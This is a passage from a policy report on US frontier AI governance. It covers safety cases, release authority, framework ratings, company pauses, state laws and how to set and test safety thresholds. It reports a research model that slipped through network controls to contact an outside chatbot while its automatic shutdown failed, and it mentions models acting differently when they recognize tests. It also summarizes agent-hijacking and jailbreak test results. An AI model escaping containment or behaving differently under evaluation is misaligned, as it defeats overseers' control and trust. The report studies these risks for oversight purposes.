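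Employees then start using the model for ordinary work. It can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so the company has to rely more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious customers, which lets it combine evidence from several accounts.

Safeguards take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, for eleven months. A test on release day cannot catch a failure that starts later, but a developer could send a few known dangerous requests through the live product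 every day and alert an engineer when one gets through.

### Writing the safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the product and the conditions of its use. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the product meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The reader starts by assuming that the product is unsafe, so a safety case must explain why passing its tests would show that the product is safe, not just list the completed tests.

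One objective in their illustration is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. No red team could measure such a small probability directly, so the argument has to connect it to things a company can measure. The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harm. Corvane cannot make that argument because C5 completes 31 of 100 practice break-ins, so it has to argue that its safeguards work.

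Here is one invented piece of C5's safety case, for its sale as an online service:

- **Claim:** An attacker has less than a 5% chance of getting help with a break-in before Corvane closes the attacker's account.
- **Evidence:** The red team got through the filters in 3 of 300 attempts, or 1%. In a separate trial, the monitoring system closed every test account by the fifth attempt. Five attempts at 1% each give a 4.9% chance of at least one success.
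- **Weakest link:** The argument assumes one account per attacker. Someone who opens 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to 63%.

A smaller problem with the claim is that, with only 300 test attempts, the true success rate could be close to 3%. An attacker would then have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. More red-teaming of the filters would fix only this smaller problem. Corvane needs to find out how easily an attacker can open new accounts, which OpenAI's framework lists as a possible test of safeguards. If it is easy, Corvane could require identity checks for the features most useful in an attack.

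Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, "defensible" arguments. Defensibility matters because a company can write a persuasive document that it cannot defend when questioned. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write well and to review. They also acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective.

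AI developers are still some way from the standard of those industries. In its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It said it was working toward full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power.

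### Who can say no

The leading companies' published rules differ on whether an internal reviewer can stop a release or only advise against it.

| Company and document | Who reviews | Who decides | The board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | A committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them |
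| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Staff and, on high-stakes questions, usually outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision and the evidence before the company goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The same councils, which must find the safety case adequate before general release | None specified |

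OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a launch, a power held only by leadership and the board. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can make a decision without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The 2026 framework still refers readers to these rules.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also sent the decision and its evidence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the company's management and elects part of its board. This gave the trust and the board a chance to object, but not a formal veto on each release. Anthropic has since reorganized the policy around periodic risk reports. Google DeepMind's councils have more formal power over a release than OpenAI's advisory group, but they are still part of the company.

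A board can check a chief executive who is too eager to launch, but it is limited as a safety reviewer because its members meet occasionally, mostly see what management gives them, and have duties to the company. Corvane's directors would be unlikely to notice the assumption about accounts in the safety case above unless a specialist who did not report to the product team pointed it out.

Staff can sometimes stop a release without formal power. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. The case is encouraging, though OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny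 at the time and its president was due at the White House the next day.

Reviewers also need time and money, and OpenAI's framework leaves it to the chief executive to provide both. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A developer can also use outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor who is free to publish has some influence over a release, even without a vote on whether it goes ahead.

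### Recording the decision

OpenAI's 2026 framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is valuable because it establishes when the approval ends. Corvane's record might read: "Approved for online sale. The approval ends if more than 2% of test attacks succeed, or if new tools raise the practice break-in score above 40." An engineer could then see that update 3, which took C5 to 44, needed a new decision.

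The record should also name the reviewers who disagreed and give their reasons. Executives would then find it harder to ignore a warning, and investigators could later tell whether anyone had foreseen a failure. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. This allows colleagues who know the model to spot omissions before outsiders do.

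### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research nonprofit SaferAI, rated the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

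They also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap between the median score and the ceiling. Companies could close much of it without new science, because other industries already have risk officers and internal auditors. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

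The frameworks also give companies a lot of discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some companies judge their risks relative to competitors' products, which could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The company would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

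These scores measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, that they scored the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. Their criteria also build on an earlier paper by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a company could reasonably dispute the benchmark. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

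The ratings are a year old and predate OpenAI's 2026 framework, which added graded risk tiers for loss of control and a documented reason for every accepted risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of a company's conduct, with 33 indicators in six areas, but covers the frameworks themselves in less detail.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic, the highest scorer, is a test case for how reliable a company's own assessment is. In August 2026 it published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July. The company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

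Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe that AI had doubled its pace.

In November, METR reviewed the August report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. A separate METR assessment that month used internal data and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The August figure measures the speed of research work, while METR's measures the progress of the models, and they cover different months. But an error in this direction matters because a company that underestimates the acceleration will prepare its safeguards too late.

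METR had warned Anthropic about this part of its reasoning months earlier. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's first report, METR objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration before research became fully automatic. It also cited earlier work showing that people give poorly calibrated answers in surveys of this kind. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and reviewed the planned changes. Outside review therefore had some effect, but it did not prevent a similar mistake in the second report.

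Readers outside Anthropic cannot fully check METR's conclusion either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the November assessment. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

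Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing the material that critics used. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought moderately better of the company because it had revealed several embarrassing problems it could have kept private, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst ones. An outside reader cannot confirm that nothing worse was left out, but a federal agency with the power to demand documents could.

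### Pauses and delays in 2026

Company promises are most believable when keeping them is expensive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company frameworks share. In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own conditions.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

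In *Path to Astra*, on September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards it required. The model went on sale that month. The 2025 rule permits this because the company itself specifies the safeguards that end the halt. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still promising to do so. The company gave up valuable training time, but it wrote the standard for Astra and judged Astra against it within a few weeks, while a launch was pending.

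The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

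Under its August procedure, OpenAI expected teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the response took about five times as long as the limit. OpenAI responded by adding two independent layers of network blocking. It also has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's program has no off switch. TechSpot reports that the company planned to retrain the model from scratch.

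In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Amodei said these measures did not follow an incident.

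The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at the company in the meantime. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security.

These decisions are good evidence that the two companies will sometimes accept losses for safety, but weaker evidence of what they will decide next time, because each company chose when to stop and resume, and rivals can keep working while another company pauses. Companies that coordinate their pauses also face legal risk. TechSpot reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

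### What binds companies to their promises

Three states have turned parts of the voluntary process into law.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
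| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require such audits. An audit can show whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a published framework cannot, but it may not show whether those tests were good enough.

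California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the developer's own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with the value of a launch. If releasing a month early were worth $200 million to a developer, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine would equal half a percent of that gain. Bad publicity or a lost government contract would probably cost the developer more than the fine.

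Penalizing companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. Suppose Corvane's framework reads "we will stop training if C5 completes 50 practice break-ins", and a competitor's reads "we may consider additional measures as appropriate". If both companies keep training models that exceed that score, Corvane has broken its framework and the competitor probably has not. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A state could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to specify certain details, such as a numerical threshold for each danger and the name of the person who can stop a release.

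OpenAI named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law. The *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and contains the instruction to halt development of a Critical model. California might therefore have difficulty fining OpenAI for ignoring that instruction, although the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on releases.

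*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, examines how California should carry out SB 53. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. Singer and his colleagues call the law a critical first step and see its approach as a way to learn about the risks without locking in rules that may soon be outdated.

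After almost a year, much of the checking still needs work. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials must also decide how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first. The report is mainly a guide to these decisions, so it does not show whether SB 53 has made any product safer. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

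The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a wider range of promises because it has long had the power to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. The inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

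Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Axios said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

A deception case could in principle cover a misleading statement in any public document, even one that no state law requires. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It first has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. It also has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices, which is easier with "we test every model before release" than with "we take safety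 seriously". It could therefore be hard to bring a deception case against a company that promised little and released a dangerous model.

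## Setting the safety thresholds

Neither state law nor the FTC can do much about a developer that promises little, so the federal phase needs limits that the developer did not write. These limits come in three kinds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as the 20 out of 100 practice break-ins at which Corvane had to add safeguards to C5. A safeguard threshold is a level of protection, such as the 2% limit on attempts that get past C5's filters. A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size.

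Testers can measure ability and protection in a laboratory, but they can only estimate risk, because it also depends on how many people attack, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves. The public cares about risk, so a limit on ability or protection is only as good as the reasoning that connects it to risk.

### Current examples

The "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are capability thresholds. The framework describes them in words, and OpenAI's staff decide which test scores correspond to them. Staff also set safeguard thresholds, the scores that safeguards must meet. The framework gives no general figure for these, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the company would accept a filter that fails against 2% of attacks or only one that fails against 0.02%.

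Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this threshold as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

That standard sets no numerical threshold, and it could permit large risks. Suppose C5 would bring $10 billion in benefits, and a disaster would cost $50 billion. The benefits would outweigh the risk as long as the chance of disaster was below 20%, but few people would accept a chance close to that.

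The bill also compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a $10 million filter would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 0.1%. C5 could pass without the filter, because its $10 billion in benefits exceed the expected loss of $1 billion. But the filter would prevent $950 million of expected harm, 95 times its cost. An IVO could insist on the filter, but the definition doesn't clearly require it. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs much less than the expected harm it prevents.

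### The legal definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 has a definition of catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act follows closely. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with one of these results:

- more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury
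- property damage exceeds $1 billion

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Small differences in wording can change which attacks a law covers. If a criminal directs C5 step by step through a break-in that does $2 billion of damage, a human is overseeing the attack, so SB 53 might not cover it. The FRONTIER Act also counts help with cyber weapons. But it excludes losses in share value, so a cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion and did $200 million of other damage would fall below its threshold.

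The figure of 50 people is a political choice. According to two California State Assembly analyses, the limit in SB 53 was more than 100 people in an earlier draft and more than 50 after later amendments. Halving the limit changed which disasters count, but testers would run the same practice break-ins under either version.

### From the definition to a test

A tester cannot work from this definition alone, because it describes a disaster, which nobody can stage to see whether C5 contributes to it. The definition also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so "foreseeable and material" could mean an annual chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

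Someone has to fill the gap with a calculation like this one, which uses invented numbers. Suppose 200 capable criminals each try once a year to get C5's help with an attack, and 2% of them get past the filters. Of those who get help, 1 in 1,000 causes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 200 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.004 a year, or an average of one every 250 years.

If the government will accept only one every 10,000 years, the filters can let through no more than 0.05% of attempts, or 1 in 2,000, so the 2% limit would be 40 times too high.

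Federal testers could measure only one number in this calculation, the success rate against the filters. Police and intelligence agencies might estimate how many criminals there are. The 1 in 1,000 would be mostly guesswork, and if the real figure were 1 in 100, the limit would have to be ten times stricter. The agency should publish these assumptions with the limit so that others can dispute them, and correct them when evidence arrives.

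The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in OpenAI's June blueprint, which never defines "severe risk" even though its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. The institute adds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber or biological capability, and no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

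### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical safety thresholds for decades. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, adopted in 1986, is that people who live near a plant should have a risk of dying soon after a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. That comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission's staff also use two guidelines that are easier to apply to a reactor. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000 years. The commission uses these figures as benchmarks for judging designs and rules, but a plant can't be fined for exceeding them.

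Engineers estimate how often such rare events happen by multiplying the probabilities of more common ones. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 25 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once every 62,500 years (25 × 50 × 50). Plants can measure these failure rates because they record every power loss and test their generators regularly.

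Assuming that failures are independent can make the estimate far too low. If a flood that disables both generators and the outside power comes once in 1,000 years, the true figure is about once in 1,000 years, however reliable each generator is. In 2011 a tsunami disabled all but one of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi. The historical rate of core meltdowns is also higher than the guideline. There have been five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, although many of those reactors were older designs.

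In aviation, each type of system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of them caused by aircraft systems. That made about one system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the rate among them.

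Manufacturers assess this by combining the measured failure rates of parts, which they can test in large numbers. They can't test for it directly because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

This method does not work for software, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. It fails when it meets a situation that its designers got wrong. Aviation regulators therefore accept an industry standard, DO-178C, instead of asking for a software failure rate. The standard sets 71 objectives that engineers must meet in planning, writing, reviewing and testing the most critical software. An AI model is more like this software than like a backup generator, but it is harder to assess because engineers cannot trace each line of it to a requirement. The aviation example is therefore weaker support for numerical limits on AI than it first appears.

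### How many trials a limit needs

Testers can still measure how often a safeguard fails, but showing that it meets a strict limit takes many trials. If a filter fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When that value is small, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

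The agency needs about 30,000 attempts with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one attempt gets through, the agency needs about 47,400 attempts in total.

| Limit to demonstrate | Attempts needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

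(These figures use a one-sided bound, which is slightly more lenient than the two-sided interval for C5's results in the first example.)

A program can easily make 30,000 attempts. At an hour per attempt, human experts would need about 15 working years in total. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is therefore realistic only for attacks that a computer can generate.

A test this strict also rejects good products. Suppose C5's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the law allows. It would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 attempts without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. The agency can make the test fairer by planning more attempts and allowing a few failures, but it must fix both numbers beforehand. If it keeps adding attempts until the result looks good, the 95% figure no longer holds.

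### Why real use breaks the assumptions

Attacks on AI models violate the formula's two assumptions, that attempts are independent and that they resemble real use.

Test attempts are often variations on one idea. If the agency's 30,000 attempts consist of 300 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the agency has only 300 independent trials. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is then about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Real attackers also learn from one another. After someone publishes the trick of splitting a request across several conversations, thousands of people can use it on the same day.

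Attackers also look for the weakest point, while a test includes only some of the attacks that testers already know. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, showed how much new attacks can change a test's results. It tested an AI agent's resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After a red team wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

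A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and the developer may change the product the week after the test. A low failure rate, even if accurate, can still mean many failures. If C5 received a million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would let 100 through.

Effort is a better measure of how well a model resists determined attackers. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A law could require that a skilled team fail to find such a method in, say, 200 hours. The result would still depend on who was on the team, but 100 rewordings of the same attack would not count as 100 separate discoveries. The agency could keep a percentage limit for ordinary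 automated attacks.

### What NIST and CAISI have published

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, has published extensive guidance on evaluating AI but has not set a safety limit for frontier models. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary and expressly does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate. Under a January 2025 draft on misuse of powerful models, developers would decide in advance what level of misuse risk is unacceptable, then measure and manage that risk before release.

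CAISI's more recent guidance is more technical. In January 2026 it published draft practices for automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, and analyze and report the results.

A NIST report the next month distinguished a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent, which is more uncertain. C5's score of 31 out of 100 is exact for those 100 break-ins, but as an estimate of its performance on similar break-ins, it has a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 41.

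CAISI has also published evaluations of particular models. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards. The American models it used for comparison complied with 8%. A federal body can therefore produce the kind of measurement used to set a safeguard threshold. But the evaluation doesn't establish that 8% is safe enough, and CAISI has no authority to decide that.

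CAISI would have continued to write voluntary standards under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also wants CAISI to supply shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. This division would protect CAISI's working relationship with developers, but another office would have to set the safety thresholds.

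### Who should set the numbers

#### Developers

Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds, though they must review their frameworks at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. They know their models best, and they can revise a test as soon as it stops being useful.

But a developer that sets its own limit can choose one it is sure to meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that nothing in the law stops a company from declaring the risks unimportant and doing almost nothing about them. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

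#### Private verifiers

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers identify their own risk thresholds, and each IVO proposes the benchmarks and metrics it will use to judge whether the developer's protections are adequate. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks, approves each IVO's plan, and can revoke an IVO's license if its methods become obsolete. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

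The bill's sponsors defended IVOs in June by arguing in an FAQ that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Agility is a plausible reason to let IVOs update tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as a pass. One IVO might accept a 2% failure rate for C5 while another insists on 0.1%, and Corvane would choose which to hire. The government could set the same limit for all IVOs and still let them compete on methods.

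#### An agency

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August, proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for every developer's framework. Developers would contribute evidence but not write the standards. Each framework would have to state its thresholds as model behavior or test results, which would rule out phrases like "as appropriate". In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set enforceable standards.

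An agency can hire specialists and publish its reasoning, but it can also come to depend on the companies it regulates, especially if they help write its methods. To change a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and justify its decision. This can take a year or more, but it gives outsiders a chance to object if the agency is about to weaken a limit for the wrong reasons.

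#### Congress

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe a democratic deficit in decisions about how much risk to accept. They want the government to specify outcomes, including risk thresholds, and leave the methods to others. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), but the distinction between outcomes and methods is useful whoever does the testing.

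Congress is the most accountable body to make this choice, but it is badly suited to choosing a benchmark. It could instead set in law the maximum yearly probability of catastrophe that any model may add, and the agency could turn that into limits that filters and other safeguards must meet. Developers could then set stricter limits for themselves. But legislators may not want to put an acceptable number of disasters in a statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not Congress, chose the nuclear safety goals, and Congress could give an AI agency the same task. If nobody chooses a number openly, the testers will in effect choose one when they decide what score passes.

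### Fixed limits, process rules and how often to change them

A fixed limit, such as C5's 2%, lets a developer plan for the test and makes it harder for officials or executives to relax the standard before a valuable launch. But developers may aim only to meet the limit. Corvane, for example, could train its filters on attacks similar to the agency's and reach 1% without becoming much safer against new attacks.

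A process rule instead requires a developer to take steps such as looking for new dangers, testing with the best available tools and defending a safety case to a reviewer. King supports this approach because technical criteria in a statute go out of date, and he adds that the model may not always be the right thing to regulate. Process rules can also cover dangers that nobody can yet measure. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous product, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the company's safety case was unreasonable.

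King's objection is strongest against numbers in a statute, since an agency can change its rules more easily. Some parts of a threshold also need changing more often than others. The public's tolerance for a disaster probably changes slowly, and the nuclear goals have lasted since 1986. C5's practice break-ins could be out of date within a year, since its score rose from 31 to 49 over five updates.

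The agency could therefore put the 2% limit in a binding rule and let its staff update the set of attacks without a new rulemaking. But better attacks make the same 2% harder to meet. In the hijacking tests, a developer's failure rate could have risen from 11% to 81% without any change to its product. The agency should run the old and new attacks on the same model and publish the difference. It should also give developers time to adjust, unless the new attacks are already in use outside the laboratory.

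The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for the first rules on frameworks and requires a review at least once a year. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. It seems reasonable to review safeguard limits every year, update the tests more often, and leave several years between reviews of the overall risk limit.

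ARI's blueprint would never let the required margin of safety fall below the level set in an earlier cycle. This would stop companies from lobbying for weaker limits each year. It would also lock in mistakes, for example if the regulator set a very strict limit because it had overestimated the number of capable attackers. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if better safety methods gave the public the same protection. Allowing corrections for bad data would also be sensible, provided the regulator published the evidence and someone outside it reviewed the change.

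For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the agency could begin with fixed thresholds for safeguards and add process rules for the dangers its tests miss. For loss of control and recursive self-improvement, it would have to rely mainly on process rules until researchers find measurements that predict real behavior. It could still set a few definite requirements, such as a working shutdown control that engineers test every week. Engineers can test the control without estimating how likely they are to need it.

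## Choosing and equipping the federal tester

Thresholds have little effect unless the people who test against them are competent and free to report a failure. Congress has five realistic candidates for the job: CAISI, a new office in the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy's laboratories, an independent commission, and government-licensed IVOs. The three main frontier AI bills of December 2026 would all create a new regulator in Commerce. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on IVOs.

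### What "independent" means

A tester can be independent of developers, of the President, or of both. It is independent of developers if its income, its access to models and its staff's future jobs don't depend on pleasing the companies it tests. It is independent of the President if a President who dislikes a result cannot replace the person responsible for it.

In month 9, federal testers got past C5's filters 46 times in 1,000 attempts. If Corvane paid those testers and could hire someone else next year, they would have a reason to count doubtful cases in the company's favor. The President's power to dismiss their boss could also bias them. People raised the same worry after the 2025 firing at the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

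A case from June 2026 shows why the second kind of independence matters. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recounts that on June 12, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. The order stemmed from another company's report, not a systematic evaluation. That company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. The administration later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed.

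Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, doesn't show that politics drove the decision. The officials may have had good evidence, but they published no test result, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was sound or motivated by a grudge.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

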